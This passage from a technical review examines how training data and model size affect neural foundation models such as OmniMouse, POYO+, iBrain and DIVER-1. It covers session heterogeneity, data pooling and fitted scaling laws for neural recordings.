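For the model with 5 million parameters, training on 323 sessions instead of 8 raised the forecasting score from 0.18 to 0.22, the score for forecasting with video from 0.25 to 0.32, and the average behavior decoding score from 0.59 to 0.69. Scores improved on all the tasks at every model size.

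With 8 sessions, adding the video to the activity of 256 other neurons raised the score by only 0.02, but with 323 sessions, adding it raised the score by 0.07. Without the video, going from 8 to 323 sessions improved predictions from the same neurons by just 0.03. This suggests that a good part of the benefit of more sessions came from learning to use the video. That makes sense, because what a model learns about processing video in one mouse applies to the others, whereas the relationships between 256 particular neurons mostly have to be learned from their own session.

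Larger models gained more from additional data, but they needed a minimum amount of it to overtake smaller ones. The larger version of NEDS had also done worse than the smaller one when trained on a single session. The scaling formula from the first section can't produce such a crossover, because its penalty for a finite model, A/N^a, always shrinks as N grows, regardless of the amount of data. Under that formula, a larger model should be better on every dataset. A formula for these curves would need a term for overfitting.

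### Gains from data and gains from design

Willeke and colleagues also trained earlier models on the same eight sessions, so the benefit of a better design can be compared with the benefits of data and size. In forecasting, the 5-million-parameter OmniMouse scored 0.18 and MtM scored 0.12. For the tasks with video, the baseline was a model by Schmidt and colleagues that combines the video with hidden variables inferred from other neurons. POYO+ was the best baseline on average for behavior.

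| Task | Better design, at 8 sessions | 8 to 323 sessions, at 5M | 5M to 80M, at 323 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Forecasting with video | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| From 256 other neurons | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| From 256 neurons and video | +0.11 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Average behavior | +0.04 | +0.10 | +0.08 |

Changing the model improved predictions of neural activity at least as much as training on 40 times as many sessions. For behavior, the amount of data and model size mattered more. Running speed is an extreme case. With eight sessions, OmniMouse scored 0.44, below POYO+ (0.47) and CEBRA (0.51), a method that compresses neural activity into a small set of dimensions. With all the sessions and 80 million parameters, OmniMouse scored 0.75.

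The design column probably overstates the advantage of OmniMouse's architecture. Willeke and colleagues note that MtM doesn't receive behavior as an input. OmniMouse does in the forecasting test, and its running speed and pupil data cover the full two seconds, including the second it has to predict, so some of the 0.06 gap in forecasting may come from this extra information. MtM was also built for spikes, and its score of 0.07 at predicting hidden neurons is low for a task central to its training. Willeke and colleagues searched for good settings for MtM and POYO+, but they ran the Schmidt model with its default settings.

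Wang and colleagues attribute their model's performance mainly to their larger dataset, but they also found a large effect of model design. When they trained their model on the recordings from an earlier study of three mice, it scored 25 to 46 percent higher than that study's model, which was trained on the same data.

Some entries in the 2023 Sensorium results are ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models. The OmniMouse ensembles each contain five models.

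| Model | Training | Natural video | Unfamiliar stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition winner, ensemble | Competition mice | 0.291 | 0.221 |
| OmniMouse 5M, single | Competition mice | 0.295 | 0.263 |
| OmniMouse 80M, single | Pretrained, shared network frozen | 0.313 | 0.274 |
| OmniMouse 5M, ensemble | Competition mice | 0.327 | 0.293 |
| OmniMouse 80M, ensemble | Pretrained, shared network frozen | 0.327 | 0.288 |

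For single models, pretraining and a sixteenfold increase in size together added 0.018 on natural video. Averaging five small models that had trained only on the ten competition mice added 0.032. The two ensembles tied on natural video, and the small one was slightly ahead on unfamiliar stimuli. Training the whole pretrained network on the competition data, instead of freezing most of it, might have done better. Still, the benefit of the pooled recordings was small enough for a cheap averaging trick to match it. (OmniMouse could also learn from the moments between videos, which the earlier entries couldn't use, so its lead over the winner isn't purely a matter of design.)

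On the 2022 images, the 80-million-parameter model scored 0.37 on the main track, where the winner scored 0.33, and both scored 0.45 on the second track.

### Are the models data-limited?

Willeke and colleagues conclude that OmniMouse is limited by data, the reverse of the usual pattern in AI, where larger models have driven progress. Their case is stronger than most in this field because they varied data and model size together. When they trained on all 323 sessions, increasing model size beyond 80 million parameters didn't help, but the 80-million-parameter model still improved as they added sessions. The extra sessions would not have helped if the models had reached the noise ceiling.

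The evidence is weakest at the largest scale, where it matters most. No dataset had between 64 and 323 sessions, so the finding that the 80-million-parameter model kept improving past 100 sessions depends on a single fivefold increase in sessions. The 300-million-parameter model was tested only on the full dataset. Several of the differences between the largest models are 0.01 or 0.02, and the comparison does not include a measure of how much results vary between training runs.

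"Inverts" is also too strong, because a language model trained on a fixed amount of text stops improving with size too. OmniMouse is unusual in leveling off at such a small size. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 150 billion tokens would suit a model with 7.5 billion parameters, almost a hundred times the size at which OmniMouse leveled off. A model evidently learns far less from a calcium sample than from a word fragment.

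Redundancy is one likely reason. Willeke and colleagues write that 60,000 neurons from eight mice already give high accuracy, probably because many neurons carry overlapping information, and they call the gains from larger datasets modest. Going from 8 to 323 sessions is about 5.3 doublings, so for the 5-million-parameter model, each doubling added on average less than 0.01 to forecasting and about 0.02 to behavior decoding. If most of a new session repeats what the model has already learned, the model can lack useful data even with many recordings.

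As the dataset grew, the gap between the 20- and 80-million-parameter models widened faster on tasks without video than on tasks with it. Willeke and colleagues suggest that the dataset may not contain enough different stimuli for the larger model to exploit. The mice were head-fixed and had no task to perform while they watched films, sports clips, photographs and several artificial patterns. On their project page, they ask for more diverse stimuli, more varied tasks, more animals and richer behavior, rather than more hours of the same experiment.

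The video encoder, the part of the network that first processes the frames, could also explain why the curve flattened on the tasks with video. The published settings list only one such encoder for all five model sizes, and it received frames of just 36 by 64 pixels. If this encoder was the bottleneck, enlarging the rest of the network would have helped very little, even with unlimited data.

Training may also have been too short. Willeke and colleagues report that the models had not fully converged on behavior decoding, and that longer training could have improved even the largest one. Limited compute could therefore explain the slight saturation there. Each training batch comes from a single session, so if the sessions take equal turns, going from 8 sessions to 323 over the same number of steps cuts the updates to each mouse's own parameters to about one-fortieth. This would make the benefit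 of data look smaller than it is. The settings also list the same learning rate for every model size. Large transformers usually train best with lower rates than small ones, so the 300-million-parameter model may have been at a disadvantage.

As the dataset grew, three of the seven evaluation mice gained more sessions of their own, while the other four always had one. In motor cortex, a subject's own sessions helped far more than other subjects' sessions. Part of the rise in OmniMouse's curves could therefore come from the extra sessions for those three mice. The published results are averaged over all seven mice, so they don't separate cross-session transfer from cross-subject transfer. Plotting the two groups separately would be a simple check.

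The conclusion holds for neural activity, but only as a finding about this network and training procedure. Adding sessions helped, and adding parameters beyond 80 million did not. The conclusion is less secure for behavior decoding because training was incomplete. Neither result shows what kind of data was missing, since each larger set added hours, mice, stimuli and repeat sessions together. The recordings are now public in Enigma's *OmniMouse Dataset*, so other groups can vary these factors separately, for example by comparing 64 sessions from ten mice with 64 sessions from 64 mice.

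## Why added sessions stop helping

OmniMouse's scores kept rising as its training data grew to 323 sessions, all from the visual cortex of mice watching videos. With more varied collections, the gains have often stopped much sooner, and some models have got worse. The usual explanation is heterogeneity, meaning differences between sessions in neurons, brain regions, tasks, equipment or the animal's state. Several groups have recently tested this by varying which sessions, neurons or datasets go into pretraining.

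### Visible and hidden differences

Some differences between sessions are visible before training begins. If one probe is in visual cortex and another is in the hippocampus, a model can't learn from the first recording how hippocampal neurons fire together. A monkey's reaches also have little in common with a mouse's turns of a wheel. *Multi-session, multi-task neural decoding from distinct cell-types and brain regions*, the paper that introduced POYO+, identifies cell type as another difference, because each brain region has its own mix of cell types, which respond differently to the same stimuli.

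Differences in equipment can be fairly harmless if the sessions have something else in common. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reused a shared core pretrained on calcium imaging and fitted the rest of the model to Neuropixels electrode recordings. The median noise-adjusted correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.64 for models trained from scratch on those recordings. The core turns images into features, and this task is the same whichever instrument records the neurons.

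Two sessions labeled with the same brain region, task and equipment can still differ because one probe drifted, one mouse was less motivated, or the spike-sorting software merged more cells in one session. The International Brain Laboratory standardized its hardware, training protocol and software, which removes many visible differences but not these hidden ones.

A small calculation shows how extra sessions can do harm. Suppose a model has to learn one number about a new session, such as how strongly two groups of neurons are linked. Each pretraining session gives a noisy estimate with a variance of 1. Because those sessions differ from the new one, their estimates are also off by an average of d. Averaging n of them gives an expected squared error of

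d² + 1/n

Adding sessions shrinks only the second term, the noise. With 84 sessions and an offset of d = 0.5, the error is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. With five well-chosen sessions and d = 0.1, it is 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21, which is lower despite the extra noise. Fine-tuning can correct some of the offset, and a flexible enough model can learn to treat different kinds of session differently. The data term in the usual scaling formula, B/D^b, always shrinks as D grows, so the formula cannot describe a model that gets worse with more data.

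### Five sessions against 84

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Data Heterogeneity Limits the Scaling Effect of Pretraining Neural Data Transformers*. They trained transformers of the same type as MtM to predict neural activity. Earlier studies had compared few dataset sizes (three for MtM and two for NEDS), which Jiang and colleagues argued was too coarse to show whether every session contributed. They therefore increased the data in finer steps, up to 84 sessions.

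Adding sessions improved predictions of the activity of individual neurons and whole brain regions less when the sessions covered different regions. This makes sense because a model can only learn how two regions interact from sessions that include both.

On other tasks, performance did improve consistently with more sessions, and for these Jiang and colleagues looked for hidden differences among the sessions. They ranked the sessions by their results in single-session fine-tuning, where a model works with one session at a time, and pretrained new models on the best ones. As few as five of the 84 sessions gave better results than the full set, so adding the other 79 had made the model worse. They conclude that earlier claims about the benefits of pooling many sessions "may be premature".

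*Not All Sessions Are Equal*, a workshop paper on the same experiments, focuses on the selection procedure, which is also the part most open to doubt. Rankings are noisy, so the top sessions probably owe some of their high scores to chance. If all 84 sessions were equally useful and their scores differed only by chance, the top five would still average about two standard deviations above the mean. Testing the chosen sessions on new data removes this chance advantage. If the ranking and the final test use the same trials, some of it remains and makes the selected set look better than it is. Ranking the sessions on one group of animals and testing the resulting model on another guards against this.

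The top five sessions might rank highly because they resemble the target recordings, in which case another animal would need a different five, or because they are cleaner recordings with more active neurons, which would help any animal. Comparing them with several random sets of five would show how much the choice matters, and testing the same five on many new animals would show whether they help other animals too.

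Training time is another possible cause, as it was for OmniMouse. If both models trained for the same number of steps, the 84-session model trained on each session about one-seventeenth as often and may have needed more steps.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to other architectures. Model size alone can change the outcome. In NDT3, 2,000 hours of pretraining lowered the smaller model's scores on one monkey's reaches but not the larger model's. OmniMouse has a different design from MtM, and its gains continued well past 84 sessions, although it had the advantage of video as a common input. The finding is therefore best read as a warning about one family of models, though it does show that a rising curve doesn't prove that every added session was useful.

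### What pooling still gains

The best evidence for pooling comes from *BrainWideBench*. Andre and colleagues pretrained models on 423 sessions from 126 mice, then fine-tuned and tested them on 29 sessions from 13 other mice. For behavior decoding, models learned from the first part of each test session and decoded the last 40 percent, by which time the probe and the animal's state could have changed. The table compares the scores of POYO trained on each test session alone, the best of seven single-session models for each behavior, and the pretrained POYO+.

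| Behavior | POYO, one session | Best single-session model | POYO+, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licking (fraction of deviance explained) | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0.678 |
| Whisker movement (R²) | 0.291 | 0.389 | 0.380 |
| Wheel speed (R²) | 0.300 | 0.330 | 0.362 |
| Right paw speed (R²) | 0.195 | 0.225 | 0.249 |
| Left paw speed (R²) | 0.136 | 0.194 | 0.200 |
| Reward (balanced accuracy) | 0.882 | 0.887 | 0.898 |
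| Choice (balanced accuracy) | 0.630 | 0.644 | 0.689 |
| Stimulus contrast (balanced accuracy) | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.267 |

POYO+ beat the best single-session model on everything except whisker movement, even though Andre and colleagues had tuned the single-session models extensively and the pretrained ones very little. Tuning a model for every session also took far more computation. Comparing against the best single-session model is more useful than comparing POYO with and without pretraining. On left paw speed, for example, pretraining appears to add 0.064 to POYO's score, but a small convolutional network achieves nearly all of that gain without pretraining.

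Some of the remaining gain may not come from the extra mice. POYO+ learned all eight behaviors together, while each single-session model learned only one, and training on wheel speed could help a model decode choice. The test set is also small, with only thirteen mice. Andre and colleagues found that changing the held-out animals did not change the order of broad groups of models, but did change the rankings within a group.

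Pretraining also improved predictions of neural activity. NDT-Stitch, a version of NDT1 with separate input and output layers for each session, scored 0.384 bits per spike on forecasting, compared with 0.343 for NDT1 trained on single sessions. On co-smoothing, it scored 0.369, above NDT1's 0.304 but below the 0.421 of LFADS, an older recurrent model trained only on the test session.

These results are compatible with those of Jiang and colleagues, because a pooled model can be better than one trained without pooling and still be worse than one trained on carefully selected data. Andre and colleagues compared pooling many mice with no pooling, so the gains could come from all 126 mice or from a small, useful subset. Zhang and colleagues found that NEDS beat its single-session baselines on every task, but those gains could also come from a subset of the pooled data.

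### Starting with the most regular neurons

Researchers can also select which neurons to train on. In *Decoding Dynamic Visual Experience from Calcium Imaging via Cell-Pattern-Aware Pretraining* (2025, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026), Bae, Richards and colleagues argue that models should first learn from neurons whose activity is statistically regular. Their method, POYO-CAP, uses the POYO+ architecture and calcium recordings from the Allen Brain Observatory. The recordings cover 13 lines of genetically modified mice. In each line, only certain types of neuron carry the calcium indicator, so choosing a line largely means choosing a cell type.

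Bae and colleagues measured regularity with two statistics. Skewness measures how lopsided the distribution of a neuron's activity is, and kurtosis measures how much rare, extreme values dominate it. An idealized neuron that is either on or off has a kurtosis of about 8 if it is on 10 percent of the time, and about 98 if it is on 1 percent of the time. The neurons they chose for pretraining had a mean kurtosis of 7, and the rest averaged 149.

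An automatic procedure set the cutoff at a bend in the sorted averages of the 13 lines. Four lines fell below it. Three consist of inhibitory neurons, which suppress other cells' activity, and one of excitatory neurons that project to the thalamus. These four lines provided 134 sessions for pretraining, and the other nine provided 299 for fine-tuning, with no animal in both groups.

During pretraining, the model received the first half of a stretch of neural activity and predicted its own internal representation of the second half. It also classified the orientation of striped patterns that the mice were watching, though this task had a very small weight in the loss. After fine-tuning on the irregular neurons, the model reconstructed film frames with a structural similarity of 0.593, where 1 is a perfect match. A model of the same design trained from scratch on all the neurons scored 0.528.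 In classifying the striped patterns, the pretrained model had an accuracy of 0.555, compared with 0.492 for the model trained from scratch. The pretrained model's scores were 12 percent higher on the film and 13 percent higher on the patterns.

| Pretraining | Film reconstruction | Striped patterns |
|---|---|---|
| None, all neurons from scratch | 0.528 | 0.492 |
| Regular neurons (POYO-CAP) | 0.593 | 0.555 |
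| Inhibitory neurons only | 0.544 | 0.537 |
| Irregular and some regular neurons | 0.543 | 0.313 |
| Random subset of the same size | 0.532 | 0.254 |
| Irregular neurons | 0.489 | 0.213 |
| Regular neurons, without the classification task | 0.496 | 0.099 |

Choosing the right neurons mattered more than having a larger variety of them. But in the last row, pretraining on the same regular neurons without the orientation labels made the model perform worse than no pretraining. The gain therefore depends on supervision as well as regularity, and part of the improvement on striped patterns may come from pretraining on the same task in other mice.

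Some of the low scores are also suspicious. The fine-tuning set had about 15 times as many samples as the pretraining set, so fine-tuning should have been able to make up for poor pretraining. Yet pretraining on a random subset cut accuracy on the striped patterns to about half that of a model trained from scratch. This looks at least partly like a problem with the training settings. The film test is also fairly narrow, because the training and test frames came from the same set of stimuli.

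Bae and colleagues then trained models of different sizes. With pretraining on regular neurons, film reconstruction improved steadily as the model grew, with a slope of 0.018. Pretraining on a mix of regular and irregular neurons gave a slope of only 0.006, even though the mix did well in small models. Without pretraining, scores were more erratic, but larger models still tended to do somewhat better, with a slope of about 0.013. These experiments varied the number of parameters, not the number of sessions. They suggest that poorly chosen data can make a larger model look useless, which matters for any claim that a model is data-limited.

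### More hours, smaller gains

Two studies from September 2026 tested pooling on more varied recordings. Both include intracranial EEG (iEEG), in which each electrode records the combined electrical activity of many neurons. Surgeons implant these electrodes for medical reasons, usually to find the source of epileptic seizures, so their positions differ from patient to patient.

Chen, Wang and Yue (2026), in *iBrain*, pretrained one model on 3,950 hours of iEEG and 3,209 hours of spikes from the Neural Pile. Each kind of signal has its own encoder, and both encoders feed the same transformer. To measure the effect of data, they pretrained models on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 7,160 hours, split about equally between the two kinds, and tested them on two monkey datasets. In MC-Maze, the monkey reached around obstacles. In Area2-Bump, a device sometimes pushed the monkey's arm while electrodes recorded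 from somatosensory cortex.

R² rose with each increase in training data. On MC-Maze, it was 0.882 with 500 hours and 0.914 with the full 7,160. On Area2-Bump, the same increase in data took it from 0.887 to 0.903. That increase is about 3.8 doublings, so each doubling added an average of 0.008 on MC-Maze and 0.004 on Area2-Bump. The gains became smaller after 2,000 hours. The overall improvement looks larger when measured by unexplained variance, which fell by 27 percent on MC-Maze and 14 percent on Area2-Bump.

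Adding data from the target task helped much more than adding other recordings. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the fully pretrained model on all the labeled trials instead of half, R² rose by 0.018 on MC-Maze and by 0.043 on Area2-Bump. On Area2-Bump, doubling the labeled trials helped more than twice as much as adding 6,660 hours of other recordings.

Chen and colleagues suggest that recordings within a subject or session repeat much of the same information, so variety grows more slowly than hours. That is plausible, but they varied only the amount of data, and the network may have been too small for the full collection. It has six layers, each representing a token with 256 numbers. Both tests also use spikes, while about half of the added hours were iEEG.

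Pretraining on both iEEG and spikes gave slightly better results than pretraining on spikes alone on all four spike datasets, with the largest gain, from 0.64 to 0.69, on random-target reaching. The shared transformer may also have received more updates in the joint version, because training alternated between batches of the two signals. Still, scores should have fallen if unrelated recordings always interfered with one another.

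*iMINDBench* (2026) reports less favorable results. This benchmark combines iEEG recorded at three institutions from people watching films. In each of its 15 tasks, a model assigns one of two labels to one second of activity, such as speech or no speech, or a bright or dark picture. The score is ROC-AUC, the probability that the model rates a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

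On Neuroprobe, the collection with the most data per session, each doubling of training data from the same session added about 0.025. The team then fine-tuned PopT-v2, a pretrained transformer that can learn from several people at once, on labeled data from the target session plus other sessions and subjects. The changes below are relative to training on the target session alone.

| Collection | Adding other sessions from the same collection | Adding the other two collections as well |
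|---|---|---|
| Neuroprobe | +0.001 | Worse than same-collection training |
| Bang! You're Dead | +0.014 | A further +0.001 |
| Pippi | +0.004 | Worse than same-collection training |

Training within a collection used 3 to 18 times as many samples as training on the target session alone, and training on all three collections used 6 to 25 times as many. Each doubling of data from the target session adds 0.025, so even tripling that data would add about 0.04. The gain of 0.001 on Neuroprobe is the same as recording the target session for about 3 percent longer would give.

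The results varied somewhat between tasks. Adding other sessions from the same collection helped in 30 of the 44 combinations of task and collection, and adding the remaining collections helped further in 19. The pooling experiments also covered only one model, which had already been pretrained on other recordings from the same source as Neuroprobe, so it may have had little left to learn from more of them.

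Data preparation had a much larger effect than pooling. *iMINDBench* compared scaling each one-second window separately with using one scale for the whole training set. Using one scale keeps differences in signal strength between windows, and in some settings it raised ROC-AUC by more than 0.10, as much as four doublings of same-session data would add.

### Redundancy, interference and alignment

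These results fit three explanations. The added sessions may be redundant, repeating what the model has already learned. They may interfere, training the model on patterns that don't hold for the target session. Or they may contain useful information that the model can't use because it fails to align the sessions, which means matching neurons or patterns in one session to those in another.

Redundancy has a simple mathematical form. If the estimates from any two sessions have a correlation of r, then n sessions are worth

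n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.1, five sessions are worth 3.6, 84 are worth 9, and no number of them is worth more than 10. This produces the kind of curve that iBrain has, where scores keep rising but by less each time. It also fits OmniMouse, which did well with only eight sessions. But in this formula extra sessions never lower the value of the set, so redundancy alone can't explain why five sessions would beat 84.

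Interference between sessions can explain why adding more stops helping. The session-selection result is the strongest evidence for this, provided that the ranking was fair and the larger model had trained for long enough. The losses on Neuroprobe and Pippi also support it, as does the drop in accuracy when Bae and colleagues pretrained on mixed neurons. But interference isn't inevitable. iBrain benefited from two very different kinds of signal, and the larger version of NDT3 avoided the loss that affected the smaller one. A larger model can learn separate rules for different sessions, instead of having to compromise between them as a model with too few parameters does.

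The cleanest experiments point to poor alignment rather than redundancy, because they use the same recordings and change only the channel order or the training task. In NDT3's tests, shuffling the channels made other sessions from the same monkey no more helpful than sessions from a different monkey. In the MtM experiments by Zhang and colleagues, sessions beyond the tenth were mostly useless with one masking scheme but still helped with a mixture of schemes. If those sessions had been redundant, changing the training task should not have made them useful.

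*BrainWideBench* also supports this. NuCLR successfully identified brain regions in new mice, while the embeddings from MtM and POYO+ were of little use for this task. This suggests that neurons in different mice share recognizable features that the main prediction models don't capture. *RPNT* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier transformers for motor decoding because they have no explicit way of handling neural signals that change over time or recording setups that differ between sessions.

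Poor alignment can also cause interference. If a model treats two unrelated neurons as the same input, their sessions will produce conflicting training signals, and adding parameters or identity embeddings may reduce the conflict. But matching the labels on recordings isn't enough. *iMINDBench* converted electrode positions and brain-region names to common systems, and pooling still helped very little. The electrodes still differed in size, shape and coverage, and the experiments don't show which differences mattered.

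Poor alignment is the best-supported explanation so far for why added sessions stop helping with recordings of individual neurons, and redundancy probably also limits large collections of similar experiments. If redundancy is the main problem, more hours of the same task would help little, and new animals, tasks and stimuli would help more. If sessions interfere with one another, laboratories would need to choose or weight them before training. If alignment is the bottleneck, a better model could get more out of existing recordings.

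## Fitting scaling laws to neural data

A formula fitted to a model's scores at several dataset sizes predicts how much the next thousand hours of recordings would help, which a laboratory needs to know when planning them. Most studies of neural foundation models plot scores against dataset size, which shows whether more data helped, but don't fit a formula. Willeke and colleagues plotted OmniMouse's scores for five dataset sizes, and Chen and colleagues plotted iBrain's for four. The Spikachu paper, *A Scalable, Causal, and Energy Efficient Framework for Neural Decoding*, has a section on "scaling laws" that compares models pretrained on 20, 49 and 75 sessions. Lachi and colleagues found that POYO and NDT* improved with added sessions in qualitatively different ways, so the right formula may depend on the network.

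Most of the fitted scaling laws come from related work on single neurons in visual cortex, human recordings with larger electrodes, and image models that predict brain activity.

### Recording time in visual cortex

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, asked how long an experimenter has to record a visual neuron before a model can predict it well. They pooled results from ten studies of mice and macaques, reading many of the values off published graphs. Their score is the share of the signal variance, the repeatable part of a response, that the model explains. The formula is

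p = 1 / (1 + e^−(k log t + c))

Here p is the share of variance explained, t is the recording time, and k and c are constants fitted separately for each brain area. The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic time axis. Rearranging it gives p/(1 − p) = e^c × t^k, so the ratio of explained to unexplained variance grows as a power of recording time. When p is close to 1, the unexplained share shrinks almost exactly as a power law, and the formula fixes its lower limit at zero.

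The fits predict that a model will explain 80 percent after about 3 hours of recording in the macaque's primary visual cortex, 8 hours in the mouse's, and 26 hours in macaque V4, a later stage of visual processing. A single Neuropixels session lasts 3 or 4 hours at most, so reaching 80 percent in V4 would require recording the same neurons over several days.

These are best-case figures, because the test images resembled the training images. Only about half of the studies varied the amount of data. The rest each reported results for a single recording length, so each curve partly reflects differences between laboratories, stimuli and models.

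Mineault and colleagues then separated the shared core from each neuron's readout. In simulations, a poor core lowered the whole curve, so even unlimited data from one neuron could not bring its model to 100 percent. They wrote this as

p = R × σ(k log t + b log R + c)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as before and R is the best score that any readout could reach with that core. R follows its own S-shaped curve, which depends on recording time multiplied by the number of neurons.

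In a fit to one earlier study of mouse visual cortex, k was 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core. If the logarithms are natural, raising a score from 80 to 90 percent takes about twice as much data for the readout and about 220 times as much for the core. No single mouse could supply that much, which is a strong argument for pooling. Mineault and colleagues tentatively conclude that two or three hours of data from a new animal would be enough to model its neurons well if the core had been trained on many other sessions.

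The core's exponent is much less certain than the close fit (R² = 0.996) suggests, because fitting five constants to one study gives the formula a lot of flexibility. The formula also assumes that doubling the number of neurons has the same effect as doubling the recording time, although Mineault and colleagues note that each could have its own exponent.

### Repeated passes over limited data

Laboratories can rarely double the amount of data they have, so they may train on the same recordings several times. In *DIVER-1*, Han, Gwon and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula that accounts for this repetition. They pretrained transformers to reconstruct hidden parts of the signal in 5,310 hours of intracranial EEG from 37 people. The models had between 13 million and 1.83 billion parameters and made up to 64 passes through the data.

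The formula, which Muennighoff and colleagues developed for language models, replaces the numbers of parameters and tokens with "effective" numbers:

L = E + A/N′^a + B/D′^b

D′ = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats, one less than the number of passes. R* sets how quickly repeated tokens lose value. The effective number of parameters, N′, has the same form, so each parameter added beyond the best model size for the unique data counts for less.

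With the fitted R* of 9.5, four passes over the data are equivalent to one pass over 3.6 times as much unique data. This multiple rises to 8.6 for 16 passes and 10.2 for 32, and it can never exceed 10.5. Repeated passes can therefore remove up to 56 percent of the data penalty left after one pass, but reducing it further requires new recordings.

Han and colleagues fitted the formula twice, for models whose tokens covered either one second or a tenth of a second of one channel:

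| Fitted value | 1-second tokens | 0.1-second tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter exponent a | 0.377 | 0.525 |
| Data exponent b | 0.350 | 0.125 |
| Loss floor E | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| R* for repeated data | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| R* for excess parameters | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Variance in loss that the fit explains | 79% | 76% |
| Effective data needed to halve the data penalty | 7 times | 260 times |

The last row, calculated from b, shows how sensitive the exponents are to the choice of fit. Both fits use the same recordings, but one implies that halving the data penalty takes 7 times as much data and the other implies 260 times as much. Han and colleagues regard the smaller exponent as a sign of an unreliable fit.

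A deeper problem with using b to plan new recordings is that the joint fit for one-second tokens relied on repeated data to estimate the value of new data. Its 31 models differed in size and number of passes but all trained on the same dataset. In a separate sweep, the team trained one model on 1 to 100 percent of the recordings, and its loss fell steadily as that share grew.

They advise adding recordings first, then training for longer, and enlarging the model last. They have good evidence for putting longer training ahead of larger models. One pass through the data with the largest model takes as much computation as 99 passes with the smallest, and the largest model did worse than smaller ones when trained for only a few passes. Performance on other tasks generally improved up to 32 passes and declined slightly at 64. The team also used a method for transferring learning rates between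 model sizes, so a poorly chosen learning rate is less likely to have put their large models at a disadvantage than in OmniMouse.

How strongly to favor data over parameters is much less certain. Han and colleagues calculated that, for models trained with two passes, the best use of a roughly billionfold increase in computation would be to grow the data more than 50-million-fold and the model less than 20-fold. But the exponents from their joint fit are nearly equal, which would imply growing the model about 20,000-fold. They attribute the difference to the number of passes. A hundredfold range of data is too narrow to support either forecast.

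A falling loss also doesn't guarantee a comparable gain in usefulness. The team pretrained a model on a subset of their recordings and used it to detect speech in Neuroprobe, the film-watching benchmark. ROC-AUC rose from 0.710 with a small subset to 0.840 with about 16 times as much data, but only to 0.847 with about 63 times as much. On the full benchmark, the best DIVER-1 model had only 13 million parameters and averaged 0.678, while a small convolutional network without pretraining averaged 0.669.

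### What "more data" can mean

A dataset can grow through longer sessions, more neurons per session, more sessions, more animals or more varied stimuli. A formula with a single dataset-size term D treats these as interchangeable. Some studies vary them one at a time. *SPINT*, for example, separately varies the number of calibration trials, training days and neurons.

Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding*, gave trials per person and number of people their own terms:

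L = L∞ + A × (trials per person)^−a + B × (people)^−b

The team divided each quantity by its median, which changes only A and B, and fitted the formula to five networks on four datasets of scalp EEG, which records brain activity through the skin. The number of people mattered most in the two large clinical datasets, while trials per person mattered more for most networks in a sleep dataset. When the team held the total amount of data fixed, the split between people and trials usually made little difference, except in a very small dataset, where 5 people with 72 windows of data each gave worse results than 12 people with 30 each.

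Han and colleagues also held the total amount of data fixed and varied the number of people from 2 to 16. Performance did not rise consistently, possibly because adding people meant less data from each one.

Longer recordings and added sessions also have different effects in forecasting. In *POCO*, Duan, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) trained a model on calcium recordings from zebrafish, mice and the worm *C. elegans*. One part of the model predicts each neuron's activity from its past activity, and another, adapted from POYO, adjusts that prediction based on the state of the whole population. Forecasts score 0 if they are no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 if they are perfect.

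When Duan and colleagues trained on longer stretches of each session, POCO improved steadily. A simple linear model showed no apparent improvement, so it couldn't use the extra minutes. Pooling sessions from the same laboratory had much less even effects:

| Recordings | Sessions | Time steps per session | One model per session | One model for all | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish, Deisseroth laboratory | 19 | 4,300 | 0.466 | 0.525 | +0.059 |
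| Zebrafish, Ahrens laboratory | 15 | 3,900 | 0.433 | 0.440 | +0.007 |
| Mice, Harvey laboratory | 12 | 15,000 | 0.415 | 0.420 | +0.005 |
| Worms, Zimmer laboratory | 5 | 3,100 | 0.329 | 0.364 | +0.035 |
| Worms, Flavell laboratory | 40 | 1,600 | 0.079 | 0.213 | +0.134 |

(The zebrafish scores are for 512 principal components, not single neurons.)

Pooling helped most where sessions were shortest and least where they were longest. This may be because a model can already learn from one long session most of what it would learn from the others. But length can't fully explain the difference, because the two zebrafish datasets have similar numbers of time steps and very different gains.

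Adding training data from other species or laboratories sometimes lowered performance. Training on all three species together lowered the score for mice from 0.420 to 0.403. A model pretrained on the Deisseroth zebrafish and adapted to new fish from the Ahrens laboratory scored 0.349, while one trained from scratch scored 0.424. In *Forecasting the Brain*, Duan and Rajan (2026) attribute the limited gains from mixing species to differences in biology and recording conditions.

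Duan and colleagues also simulated groups of 16 individuals, each a network of 300 neurons, and varied how similar their wiring was. Pooling helped more when the individuals' connection strengths had a correlation of at least 0.9975. Real brains may not have to be this similar for pooling to help, especially since several models that did badly on real recordings beat POCO on the simulated ones.

### Brain data for models trained on images

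A model of visual cortex can learn much of what it needs from ordinary images. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) compared the value of three resources: images for pretraining, brain data for fine-tuning the network, and brain data for fitting the readouts. They used more than 600 image models and eight datasets from monkeys and humans, recorded with electrodes, fMRI (which tracks blood oxygen), EEG and MEG (which detects the brain's magnetic fields). Their score is a correlation divided by the noise ceiling.

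For pretraining, they fitted

S = E − A × (X + 10^λ)^−a

where S is the score, E is now a ceiling, and X is the number of images, parameters or computations. The constant λ allows the curve to start flat. Scores improved with all three but leveled off on every dataset, and they leveled off earliest with parameters. At large scales, networks with quite different designs converged on similar scores.

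Fine-tuning on brain recordings kept improving scores as the team added data, with no clear plateau. The exception was one noisy EEG dataset, where fine-tuning slightly lowered scores. The gains were small. A small vision transformer's average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its image classification accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent.

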